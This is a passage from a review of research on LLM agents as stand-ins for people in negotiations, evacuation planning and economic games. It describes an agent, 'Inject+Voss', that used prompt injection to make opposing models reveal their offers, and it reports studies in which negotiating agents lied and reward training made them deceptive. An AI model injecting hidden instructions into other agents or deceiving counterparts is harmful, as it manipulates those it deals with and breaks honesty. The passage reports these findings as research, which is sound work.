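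The most direct way to calibrate the results would be to have people play Payne's game with the same briefings, menu and rules. If they also refused every concession and used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, we would have good reason to think the game's design caused this behavior. If they stopped escalating much earlier, the models would be poor substitutes in this game, even for wargamers. Until someone runs that comparison, researchers can use the tournament to form hypotheses about leaders, such as that a final deadline makes a cautious leader dangerous, but not to judge how likely those hypotheses are to be true.

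## Simulated negotiations

Negotiations are easier to simulate than nuclear crises because researchers can give each side exact private values for every possible outcome. The program records each offer and message, then calculates what each side gained from the final terms. People can play the same game in under an hour, so researchers can easily collect a human benchmark, although many studies don't include one.

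### How a deal creates and divides value

Suppose a seller will accept any price of at least 60 and a buyer will pay up to 100. Neither knows the other's limit. Each limit often reflects that side's best alternative, such as a dealer's standing offer to buy the item for 60. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no deal, so they have 40 to divide. A price of 85 gives the seller 25 of this and the buyer 15. If they negotiate only about price, one side can gain only at the other's expense.

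Now suppose they can also agree on fast delivery, which would cost the seller 5 but is worth 20 to the buyer.

| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 85, normal delivery | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Price 85, fast delivery | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Price 93, fast delivery | 28 | 27 | 55 |

In the last deal, the seller gives way on delivery and the buyer gives way on price, and both do better than in the first deal. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. It is harder than it looks because a buyer who reveals how much fast delivery is worth may lead the seller to charge more for it.

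### A competition between 451 agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a used chair. Every agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and the researchers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely on the prompt writer's advice.

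In the furniture negotiations, an agent's score was the difference between the agreed price and its best alternative. In the contract negotiations, each agent could earn up to 3,500 points and received 500 if the talks failed. The researchers added both sides' points to measure the value created. They also had each agent complete a questionnaire on its satisfaction with the outcome, the process and its opponent.

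GPT-4.5 then rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both.

Two findings from research on human negotiators also held for LLM agents. Warm agents reached more deals and left their opponents more satisfied. In the contract negotiations they also earned more points, because fewer of their talks failed. When talks did end in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, while dominant agents claimed more.

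Warmth is less useful to a negotiator who has a good alternative to a deal. In the employment negotiations, 69% of talks ended in a deal and agents averaged 1,634 points. A failed negotiation was worth 500 points, which implies that deals averaged about 2,144. If warmth raised an agent's deal rate to 79%, the agent could give away about 210 points per deal without lowering its average score. If failure had been worth 1,500 points, it could have given away only about 80.

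The designers seem not to have expected warmth to help, since they made their agents colder and more dominant on average after seeing their preliminary results. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes "The Art of the Deal", an agent which was instructed that only winning mattered. Its opponents often walked away, so it struggled to gain much. "Therapist 2.0", which built rapport and then used what it learned to extract value, did well on every measure of value and satisfaction.

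Vaccaro and colleagues did not randomly assign warmth, so better designers may simply have written warmer prompts. Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, found that competitive and cunning personas did better than altruistic ones in a buying and selling game. The two findings may not conflict, since Vaccaro and colleagues report that warm agents earned more only in negotiations with several issues.

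The competition's support for negotiation theory may also be partly circular, like the support that Payne's games gave to theories of international relations, because GPT-4o mini was almost certainly trained on a great deal of negotiation advice. Instructing the model to forget that advice does not remove it.

Data from human participants give the satisfaction scores some support. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model read transcripts of negotiations involving people and rate each one from a participant's point of view. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' own, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. That is good enough to compare large groups of negotiations, but not to judge whether a particular person felt fairly treated.

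### Tactics that work on language models

Some successful tactics had no human equivalent. An agent called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, hiding an instruction to the opposing model in an ordinary message. It asked its opponent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its final one, and promised that the answer would not be visible, a trick that would hardly have fooled a human. Whenever the opponent later made a worse offer than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation author Chris Voss. The agent was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for its opponents' satisfaction.

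Before every negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote an analysis of its aims, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point, and hid this analysis from its opponent. People are routinely advised to prepare this way, but no person could do it as thoroughly in nearly 400 negotiations. Many newer models reason before they answer without being asked, so this tactic would probably give an agent a smaller advantage today.

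### People and agents in the same negotiation

Few studies have people and LLM agents carry out the same negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents in supply chain negotiations with a calculated rational benchmark, and *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) compares agents with the predictions of game theory. These comparisons show how well agents bargain, but not whether people would bargain the same way.

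*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has a human benchmark. In the study, 23 pairs of students at a leading American business school negotiated a job offer with several issues, and pairs of agents negotiated the same offer. The table shows the value the pairs created as a share of the maximum possible.

| Negotiators | Share of maximum value | Difference from students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | Significantly higher |
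| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | Not significant |
| Students | 0.874 | |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | Significantly lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | Significantly lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | Significantly lower |

These figures probably make language models as a group look better than they are, because the researchers started with 326 models and excluded those that could not complete this same job negotiation or did not reliably walk away when no acceptable deal existed.

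Students also negotiated directly with GPT-5, and about 92% of the talks ended in a deal. When only the price of a property was at stake, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it outperformed the students, but GPT-5 always played the buyer, and no pairs of students played the same scenario, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from the role. In a job negotiation with randomly assigned roles, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly different from an even split.

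Other models divide the gains differently from people. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled at about $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. Whether buying or selling, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini tended towards $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept.

Simulated people behaved more like real people in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports an average offer of 41 out of 100, within the 40 to 50 that people usually offer. But the game is one of the best-known experiments in economics, so the match could come from published results in the model's training data.

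How often LLM agents walk away from a negotiation depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) used 248 conversations in which people role-played a dispute over a sports jersey bought online for a sick nephew. The two sides argued about a refund, a negative review and an apology. The researchers gave agents similar personality profiles and ran 250 disputes per model. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents walked away from 53% of their disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents almost never did.

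A model that resembled people in one respect could still differ from them in another. Of the four models, Claude came closest to people's mix of threats, facts, proposals and appeals to rules, but it expressed far more anger than they did. All four models expressed more anger than people on average, and their anger varied less between conversations.

There is less evidence on deception. Zhu and colleagues had a language model judge how often agents lied in negotiations with other models. The rates included 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. There is no human rate for comparison because the student pairs reported only their final terms, which do not show who lied. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to gain slightly more. *Used Car Salesbots?* found that training agents with rewards for their bargaining gains made them deceptive. An agent trained this way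 might become a better negotiator but still differ from people in how often it lies or what it lies about.

### Negotiating well and negotiating like a person

Agents can match people's results while behaving quite differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for most colours and made three proposals. The researchers then gave agents the same chips and values. In the three-colour version, the human groups achieved 59% of the maximum gain and the best language-model agents achieved 62%.

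The human players proposed trades that looked fair, but other players often rejected them. The agents offered to give away more, and other agents usually accepted. People traded only with people and agents only with agents, so whatever one agent conceded went to another agent and still counted towards the group's total. An agent that conceded as readily to a person might do much worse.

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a negotiation in which a simulated buyer offered $350 and the seller asked for $375 instead. A person would normally have raised the offer, but the buyer lowered it and still got a deal because the seller was also a language model.

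Meta's Cicero (2022) could compete with people at Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and betray alliances through conversation, but it didn't negotiate as they do. It reached human-level performance by combining a language model with strategic planning, according to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports on two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them but was weak at deception and persuasion, so it won mainly through better strategy.

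Personality also affects agents and people differently. In the Taiwan Strait wargame, making every player a pacifist or a sociopath changed nothing, but in the jersey dispute, personality had more effect on agents than on people. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between people's personality traits and how well they did, but more agreeable agents did worse in all three models tested. This may be partly because the researchers had also made agreeable agents value an apology more. People usually began by establishing the facts and made proposals later, whereas most of the agents made proposals from the start and conceded earlier.

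The training that turns a language model into a chatbot may explain part of the gap. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, with one model in each pair having this training and the other lacking it. Each model received the record of a game up to a person's decision, such as whether to accept an offer, and had to predict that decision. Across bargaining, price negotiation and two other kinds of repeated game, the model without chatbot training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The model with the training predicted better in one-round games and in the first round of longer ones.

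Shapira and colleagues argue that the training teaches models to expect behaviour that people approve of, but that people who have a history with an opponent also bluff and retaliate. This fits Cheung and colleagues' finding that chatbot training introduced biases into moral decisions. However, Shapira and colleagues tested predictions of single choices rather than whole conversations, so their results don't show that a model without this training would negotiate realistically.

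An agent that buys supplies for a company needs to negotiate well, and an unusual style may even help. But if a researcher wants to know whether a proposed rule would cause wage talks to collapse, the agents need to make the same mistakes people make, including turning down deals that would benefit them. High scores against other agents are little evidence that they do.

### What the simulated negotiators lack

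Most of these agents have no reputation to protect. Agents in the competition kept no memory of earlier opponents, so "Inject+Voss" could trick one after another without any of them warning the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that one-off negotiations leave out reciprocity and long-term planning. Researchers could add both by letting agents meet repeatedly and read about each other's past conduct, but would then need people to play the repeated game too.

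Fatigue is harder to add to a simulation. The rental negotiations lasted about 20 messages on average, and the agents did not tire from one negotiation to the next. Human negotiators sometimes keep talks going through the night until someone gives in from exhaustion. Researchers can tell an agent in the prompt that it is tired, but the agent will then imitate tired people based on what it has learned about them.

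Many negotiators also have constituents. A union leader has to persuade the members to accept the deal, and a foreign minister may need a vote in parliament. A leader may reject a good offer because accepting it would look weak, or may point to angry members to win a better one. The negotiations described here had only two or three parties, each deciding for itself. Researchers could add simulated members who vote on each deal, but they would then have to check whether those members behave realistically too.

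Finally, agents lose nothing when a negotiation goes badly. Qian and colleagues paid their human players according to their gains, but gave the agents the same dollar amounts only as numbers in a prompt. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500, and the user would have to cover the extra $400.

Losses may also affect how people treat an agent. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people bargained with either another person or a GPT-based agent. In one condition, the agent's earnings could affect another participant, so a hard bargain might cost a real person money. Researchers could add a similar condition to studies of simulated leaders to test whether human players become more cautious when their decisions can hurt someone, though this would not make the agent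 feel a loss.

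## Simulation in emergency planning

The success of an evacuation depends on how thousands of people respond to a leader's decisions, so researchers who work with emergency planners use LLM agents to simulate the public and leave the decisions to real officials. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) describe a project that changed a university's emergency procedures. They knew of no earlier case in which officials had made such a simulation part of their work.

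From May 2024 to August 2025, the researchers worked with five members of the university's emergency team: a senior director for disaster recovery, two directors responsible for the university's reputation and social media, and two emergency specialists. The team plans for storms, floods, shootings and large events. It usually started from the previous year's plan and did not routinely use simulations.

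### What a drill cannot show

A live drill can test whether volunteers know their posts, but it can't show how a frightened crowd will behave. People who know it is a drill have no reason to run, ignore instructions or go back for a missing child. If organisers hid this, they might cause a real panic, so the ethical objections to staging an international crisis apply here too.

Drills are also costly, disruptive and difficult to scale, according to the conference poster *LLM-Driven Agents for Evacuation Simulation in SUMO*. The university's graduation ceremony draws nearly 13,000 people, and planners who wanted to compare four evacuation plans would have to assemble that crowd four times. Real emergencies cannot replace drills, because nobody can predict, control or repeat an event such as a hurricane, as Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Large Language Model Agents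 for Piloting Social Experiments*.

Planners therefore rely on tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an emergency, often around a map. A member of the university's team complained that these exercises assume "a kind of blank human" who behaves like everyone else.

### Five versions of the simulation

| Version | Agents | Situation | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Campus lockdown | Students misread announcements and spread rumours online |
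| 2 | 500 | Evacuation of the graduation ceremony | Students choose exits in a simplified stadium |
| 3 | 3,000 | Severe weather at the ceremony | Aisles, bottlenecks, volunteers and students with limited mobility |
| 4 | Nearly 13,000 | Normal departure from the ceremony | Families and friends |
| 5 | Nearly 13,000 | Severe weather and bomb threats | Extra exits and new positions for volunteers |

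Officials distrusted the first version because they could not check it. Students discuss emergencies partly in private channels, so the researchers had no records to compare with the simulated rumours. They switched to the graduation ceremony, an annual event they could watch.

The officials' criticism shaped the later versions. When they saw simulated students who all moved at the same speed, one specialist asked about people who would need a ramp. Another official pointed out that each graduate would probably bring at least two relatives. The researchers added families after watching the ceremony in May 2025. Relatives and friends made up more than half of the crowd there, and the worst congestion formed near their seats.

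### What each agent knew and could do

In the final system, GPT-4.1 made the agents' decisions. Each agent had a persona and a seat, and most belonged to a group. Of the 2,928 students in the main sample, 2,000 came with one to eight relatives or friends, 800 belonged to groups of students, and 128 were alone.

Each agent was told the official announcement, its location, who was close by, what its group had written and what any nearby volunteer recommended. It was also told the direction and approximate distance of all four exits. It could choose one of 12 destinations, such as an exit or a family meeting area, and send its group a message. Ordinary program code then moved the agent and slowed it down in dense crowds.

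Fifty simulated volunteers each recommended an exit. When an agent heading elsewhere came close to a volunteer, the agent's whole group had a 50% chance of stopping to decide again. This probability was an assumption, which weakens the simulation's finding that moving the volunteers hardly affected evacuation times.

The agents knew where every exit was, which relatives visiting a stadium for the first time would not. The agents could also see less than 1% of the stadium's length, whereas real visitors could see a crowd at a distant exit. Both unrealistic assumptions could affect which exits become congested.

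### What the university changed

| Change | Status in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Show recorded simulations when training volunteers | Done before the May 2025 ceremony |
| Train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is in one place | Adopted |
| Use different evacuation procedures for different emergencies | Adopted |
| Open an unused exit in the north-west corner | Under formal review |
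| Create an exit behind the stage | Dropped after a simulated test |

The evidence for this influence is fairly good. The team recorded the changes in its after-action reports, which review each major event, and committed to using the simulation again. But the published account comes from the researchers who built the system, and no comparison team worked without it. Experienced planners might have separated storms from bomb threats without the simulation.

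The size of a simulated benefit did not determine what the university adopted. In the severe weather scenario, the time it took for 80% of the agents to leave fell by 23% when the north-west exit was opened. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for this figure and no comparable figure for the two procedures the university adopted. The procedures and the exit probably differ in status because the team could change its own training but needed approval to alter the stadium. Even its authority over procedures was limited, because the police take charge during a bomb threat.

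Nobody has tested whether the changes make people safer. Li and colleagues suggest measuring whether volunteers trained with the simulation act differently in drills, which would be a practical first step.

### A useful simulation can be wrong

The university first used the simulation in training before anyone had compared it with a real ceremony. The recordings came from the third version, which included no families and so missed the worst congestion. They may still have helped volunteers, since they showed students choosing distant exits and colliding long before they reached the gates. Volunteers can prepare for this problem without knowing how many students will cause it.

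The follow-up study *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) let five emergency professionals change a simulation of 12,278 people while it ran. During a simulated shooting, one of them noticed that agents with limited mobility were crossing the whole stadium because only one exit had a ramp. The team had not raised this problem in its tabletop exercises. The paper reports that the observation led to changes in infrastructure but does not describe them.

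This discovery hardly depended on the language model's accuracy. Anyone could confirm it by checking where the ramps were, and the problem would remain whether 20 people needed a ramp or 200. The 23% gain from the north-west exit depends more on the model's accuracy, because it varies with how many people would choose that exit and how quickly they would reach it.

The same study also shows how a simulation can mislead. During the simulated shooting, agents gathered in orderly groups because the program required them to agree before moving. One professional objected that real people would panic and scatter. That expectation also needs checking. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) notes that studies of evacuations have found people delaying and gathering their belongings.

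When an agent does something unexpected, planners have to decide whether they have found a gap in the plan or a fault in the model. In one run, agents ignored an announcement and kept walking towards an exit near a fire. The official in charge concluded that the plan had assumed people would obey. The agents' stated reasons can help planners think through such a case, but they can't show that real people would have the same ones.

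Li and colleagues call the planners' corrections a "fix-it" response and consider it one of the main benefits. Seeing a faulty simulation prompted officials to mention family meeting points, which had not come up in interviews. But neither study tested whether a conventional crowd model or a better map would have prompted the same ideas at lower cost.

### Conditions for usefulness

Li and colleagues conclude that a simulation is most likely to be worth the effort when planners can observe a routine version of the event, have the power to change something, and can discuss the results in practical terms, such as how long people take to leave. They suggest hospital bed allocation and recurring transport disruptions as other suitable uses. They expect more difficulty with national security strategy, which often has no stable routine to observe. By these standards, the simulated nuclear crises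 described earlier are poorly suited to guiding plans.

The first condition is meant to build trust. In June 2025, three officials judged that the fourth version matched the ordinary departure they knew, and one said it reproduced the usual 20 minutes. They were then willing to use it to explore emergencies. Li and colleagues call this a "trust bootstrap".

This is a reasonable account of how officials came to trust the system, but a weaker justification for that trust. The researchers had redesigned the simulation after watching the ceremony, so reproducing that ceremony was not a prediction. Matching the behaviour of a calm crowd also provides little evidence that the simulation would match that of a frightened one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed behaviour under threat, and the orderly groups in the simulated shooting suggest that this limitation matters.

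### False confidence

Critics cited by Li and colleagues warn that such systems make speculation look concrete, which gives decision-makers misplaced confidence. A planner watching 13,000 dots leave an accurately drawn stadium may forget that a language model chose where they went. Li and colleagues found that fluent, plausible agents made this overconfidence worse when their surroundings lacked detail, because officials could not easily tell where the simulation stopped being reliable.

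Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, simulated a moving threat in a public square. In the simulation, 89.5% of agents who knew of a usable exit got out, compared with 1.05% of those who did not. These figures are exact because a program can count its agents, but they are not estimates of how many real people would escape. They suggest that knowledge of exits may matter a great deal, which planners could check with visitors to a real square.

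Planners can also overlook the assumptions behind a simulation's result. *WhatIf* lists the basis for each of its simulation's rules in an appendix and reports that several have no good public source, including the rule for how much approaching police disrupt a gunman. A planner who chose between two police deployments by counting simulated deaths would be relying partly on a guess about that disruption.

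### Comparisons with real disasters

Wildfires provide the most detailed comparison with real behaviour. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of people who had lived through one of three American fires, unlike the wildfire exercise with students. Models received a resident's survey answers and predicted whether that person had evacuated or stayed.

GPT-4o on its own correctly predicted whether people left or stayed 73.8% of the time, but it identified only 31% of those who stayed. The published rates imply that about 16% of the people in this test stayed, so predicting that everyone left would have been right about 84% of the time but would have missed all the people who stayed, who were the most likely to need rescue.

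The researchers then built a guided version that first assesses the threat to the person and the risk to the home, following a theory of evacuation decisions, and reviews its past mistakes on similar people. In the hardest test, they fitted it to one fire and applied it to another in a different state.

| Method | Kincade Fire, correct | Kincade Fire, stayers found | Marshall Fire, correct | Marshall Fire, stayers found |
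|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict leaving | 80% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73% | 23% | 57% | 30% |
| Guided GPT-4o | 73% | 80% | 76% | 90% |
| Guided Claude 3.5 | 77% | 87% | 87% | 92% |

The test samples seem to differ slightly between methods, but the guided versions were clearly much better at finding people who stayed. On the Kincade Fire, however, they also produced many false alarms. Only 43% of the people guided Claude predicted would stay actually did.

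These results support correcting a model with human data rather than relying on a persona prompt alone. They probably overstate what planners could achieve before a fire, because people answered the survey afterwards and their answers included details such as whether they were in an area under evacuation orders. They may also have misremembered. The models are now old, but a newer one would need the same test. According to the University of Florida's *Multi-university AI research may revolutionize wildfire evacuation*, three universities have a grant of nearly $1.2 million to build simulations of this kind for emergency managers.

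*Large Language Model–Enhanced Agent-Based Modeling for Intelligent Crowd Evacuation under Disaster Scenarios* (Yang, Zhang and Gu, 2026) recreates the 2011 tsunami in the Japanese village of Arahama, where the wave arrived about an hour after the earthquake. It compares the simulation with reports of 200 to 300 casualties and 520 people sheltering in tall buildings. The agents' route choices matched the observed pattern more closely than those of a conventional model with fixed rules. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one famous disaster, accounts of which may be in the language model's training data.

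In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) simulated New York's 8.4 million residents during the COVID-19 pandemic. To limit the number of queries, they asked a language model whether each type of resident would stay at home or go to work, then sampled each individual's decision from the answers. They set other parts of the simulation, including how easily the virus spreads, so that its results matched real case and unemployment figures.

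That fitting can hide errors in behaviour. Suppose simulated residents stay at home twice as often as real ones did. The simulation would produce too few infections, so the fitting would make the simulated virus more contagious until the totals matched. The model would then reproduce past infection totals, but its predictions could be badly wrong for a policy that persuaded more people to stay at home.

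A fairer test is to fix every setting in advance and predict a future event. The university could do this cheaply each year by recording the simulation's forecast of how long each stadium section will take to empty after graduation, then timing the crowd.

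## How closely the agents behave like people

Agents can behave like people at three levels: average behaviour, the variety between individuals, and the process behind a choice. If the university timed its graduation crowd and the forecast proved right, planners would know that the simulated crowd behaves like the real one on average. They wouldn't know whether the agents differ from one another as much as people do, or whether an agent heads for an exit for the reasons a person would. The table shows what researchers have tested in the main cases so far.

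| Case | Human benchmark | Level tested |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram's experiment | 40 men | Averages, and where defiant subjects stopped |
| Field experiments | Published results | Averages |
| Leading a team | 249 leaders who also led people | The leaders' scores, not the agents' realism |
| Chief executives' dilemmas | 307 people, none chosen as executives | Variety (link between values and choices) |
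| Who gets the kidney | Published averages | Averages, and process through questions about responsibility |
| Taiwan Strait wargame | 214 experts in 48 teams | Averages, and consistency between moves |
| Nuclear tournament | None | None |
| Dispute over a jersey | 248 conversations | Averages, variety and process |
| Leaving a graduation ceremony | Officials' knowledge of the usual departure | Averages |

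The agents' average responses were sometimes close to people's, but the variety of their responses and the way they reached decisions usually matched less well. In the wargame, personas made no difference and the debates were oddly harmonious. The simulated executives showed a weaker aversion to harm than people do.

### A right total from the wrong individuals

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared all three levels in one game. Nine open models took the places of people in a large prisoner's dilemma experiment. In each round, a player chooses either to cooperate with all their neighbours in a network or to defect against all of them. Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 10 while the cooperator earns nothing, and two defectors earn nothing.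 The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

The models cooperated at very different rates. Llama 4 came closest to people, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did. Like people, the agents also cooperated about as much in a regular grid as in a network where some players had many more neighbours than others. Part of this agreement comes from the researchers choosing the model that best matched people. The next table shows the percentage of rounds in which players cooperated and the standard deviation between players.

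| Network | Average, people | Average, Llama 4 | Spread, people | Spread, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8 | 29.1 | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven network | 40.5 | 31.4 | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, new neighbours every round | 29.2 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, new neighbours every round | 32.2 | 36.1 | 20.9 | 8.9 |

In three of the four networks, the agents varied less than half as much as people did. The agents also followed different rules. The researchers estimated how likely players were to cooperate given their own last move and the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated. For players on the fixed grid who had just cooperated themselves, the simulated probability typically differed from the human one by about 40 percentage points. For those who had just defected, the agents responded to their neighbours in the opposite way to people. Replacing a fifth of the agents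 with players that chose at random cut the 40-point error to about 26, so a lack of randomness explained only part of it.

An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose players cooperate with probability a + b × (share of neighbours who cooperated last round). Once cooperation settles at a level c, it satisfies c = a + bc, so c = a/(1 − b). Now suppose a reward for cooperating raises a by 10 percentage points in each of three populations.

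| Population | a | b | Cooperation before the reward | Cooperation after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who follow their neighbours | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% | 60% |
| Agents that ignore their neighbours | 0.40 | 0 | 40% | 50% |
| Agents that do the opposite of their neighbours | 0.50 | −0.25 | 40% | 48% |

Before the reward, comparing averages could not distinguish these populations. The reward raises cooperation among real people by 20 points because each person it persuades to cooperate also encourages their neighbours, but a simulation built from either kind of agent would predict a rise of at most 10 points.

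Too little variety can mislead planners in the same way. Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 residents always obey a flood warning and 600 never do. A simulation in which every agent has a 40% chance of leaving would also have about 400 people leave. But a second warning would lead about 240 more simulated residents (40% of the remaining 600) to leave, and no real ones. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that matching the total may be enough for a forecast under conditions close to the original experiment. Designing an intervention also requires matching how individuals behave.

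### Knowing how people divide and imitating one person

Much larger collections of human data show the same weakness. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict how groups of people had split on questions from 20 datasets. A score of 0 means a model did no better than assuming every answer was equally popular, and 100 means a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Chatbot training improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but worsened them where people were divided, and we would expect advisers to be divided in a crisis.

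*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how much probability each model gave to what a participant did. Models with chatbot or reasoning training predicted participants' behavior less accurately than the same models without it in almost every comparison. The average drop in accuracy was small (0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations, depending on the kind of training), but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of the Qwen models.

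Binz and colleagues also added details about each participant, such as age, education and questionnaire scores. This changed prediction accuracy by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. A persona prompt may therefore make a simulated crowd look more varied without making any agent more like the person it describes.

The larger chatbots in *SimBench* did better than the same models before chatbot training, which seems to conflict with the results of Binz and colleagues, but the two studies used different tasks. Hu and colleagues asked the chatbots to state what percentage of people would choose each answer, which resembles the observer mode that worked best for field experiments. Binz and colleagues had every model predict one person's next response. A chatbot may be able to estimate how a population's answers divide and still imitate individuals poorly.

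### Stated odds and past outcomes

Leaders seldom know the odds of an outcome, but they often know what happened in similar cases. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested whether seeing past results instead of stated odds affects models' choices as it affects people's. They gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between two gambles. One version stated the odds, for example a 70% chance of $100. The other listed 20 or 100 past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and five of nothing, and left participants to work out the odds.

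The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, followed almost exactly the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. For the leading reasoning models, the correlation with this rule was between 0.86 and 1, compared with 0.14 for people. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, had correlations below 0.5 with the rule, but they didn't choose much like people either. Of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to people, with a correlation of 0.42 with their choices.

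The choices of all the leading models moved closer to people's when the models saw past results instead of odds. The conversational models changed a great deal and the reasoning models only moderately. People changed too, and became more like the calculator. Researchers might therefore get more human-like choices from a simulated leader by describing precedents than by stating probabilities, though this evidence comes from only three pairs of gambles.

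The conversational models' choices also depended heavily on which gamble came first and on whether the prompt described gains or losses. These factors affected people and the reasoning models much less.

### Better reasoning and pressure

Models may become worse stand-ins for people as they learn to reason. Of the three kinds of training Binz and colleagues tested, reasoning training caused the largest average loss. With extra reasoning time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on *SimBench* fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that models divide money more fairly than people do, cooperate more often in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and come closer to the game-theoretic solution in guessing games.

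But reasoning can also make a model behave more like people. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had players look for the one button among four that showed red 90% of the time, while the others showed red 50% of the time. Players pressed buttons for between two and 15 rounds and then guessed which button it was. People were right in about 61% of games, close to the 68% that perfect play would achieve. Extended reasoning made the models much better at drawing conclusions from what they had seen, and they weighed evidence more like people did. It improved their choice of which button to press less, and people still chose better than every model.

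These findings are consistent if the effect of reasoning depends on how well people reason about the task. People played almost perfectly with the buttons but were far from the calculator's answers with the gambles, so a model that gets closer to the correct answer becomes more like people in the button task and less like them in the gambles. Pressure probably makes people reason less well. If so, a model that reasons well would least resemble a leader under pressure, which is the situation crisis researchers care about most.

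None of these studies put people under pressure, so this remains a guess. Researchers could test it by giving people either ten seconds or ten minutes to make the same decisions and varying how long a model reasons about them. If the model's decisions matched those of the hurried people after brief reasoning and those of the others after long reasoning, researchers could shorten its reasoning to imitate haste.

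The closest evidence comes from simulated negotiations with a deadline. In Andric's *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns and were told that an authority would then decide anything still open. Without structured notes on the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement, whether or not the model reasoned first. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn of every run. DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning looked far more human because they softened their positions in 93% of runs about emergency power cuts, but they never reached an agreement.

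Holding out might be sensible when leaving the decision to the authority carries no penalty. But simple scripted negotiators that conceded as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs under the same rules. No human participants played these games, but Andric notes that real American negotiations over regulations reach full consensus about a third of the time, which makes near-universal failure look implausible.

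### Leaders who say "we"

Reasoning tests examine deliberate choices, but some behaviour comes from processes that people don't control. Psychologists have found that leaders say "we" more often and "I" less often than their subordinates. *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?* (Deng and Mihalcea, 2025) looked for this pattern in 41 simulated groups, using the design of an experiment with 41 human groups. Each simulated group had four members, including one leader, and ranked ways to improve customer service.

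Of the largest models from four developers, only GPT-4o reproduced the human difference between leaders and subordinates in how often they say "I", and only with three of four persona prompts. None used "we" as people do. Llama 3.1 70B always answered correctly when the researchers asked whether leaders or subordinates say "I" more, but its agents never showed the pattern. GPT-4o's agents lost the human pattern when the researchers had them reflect and plan before speaking.

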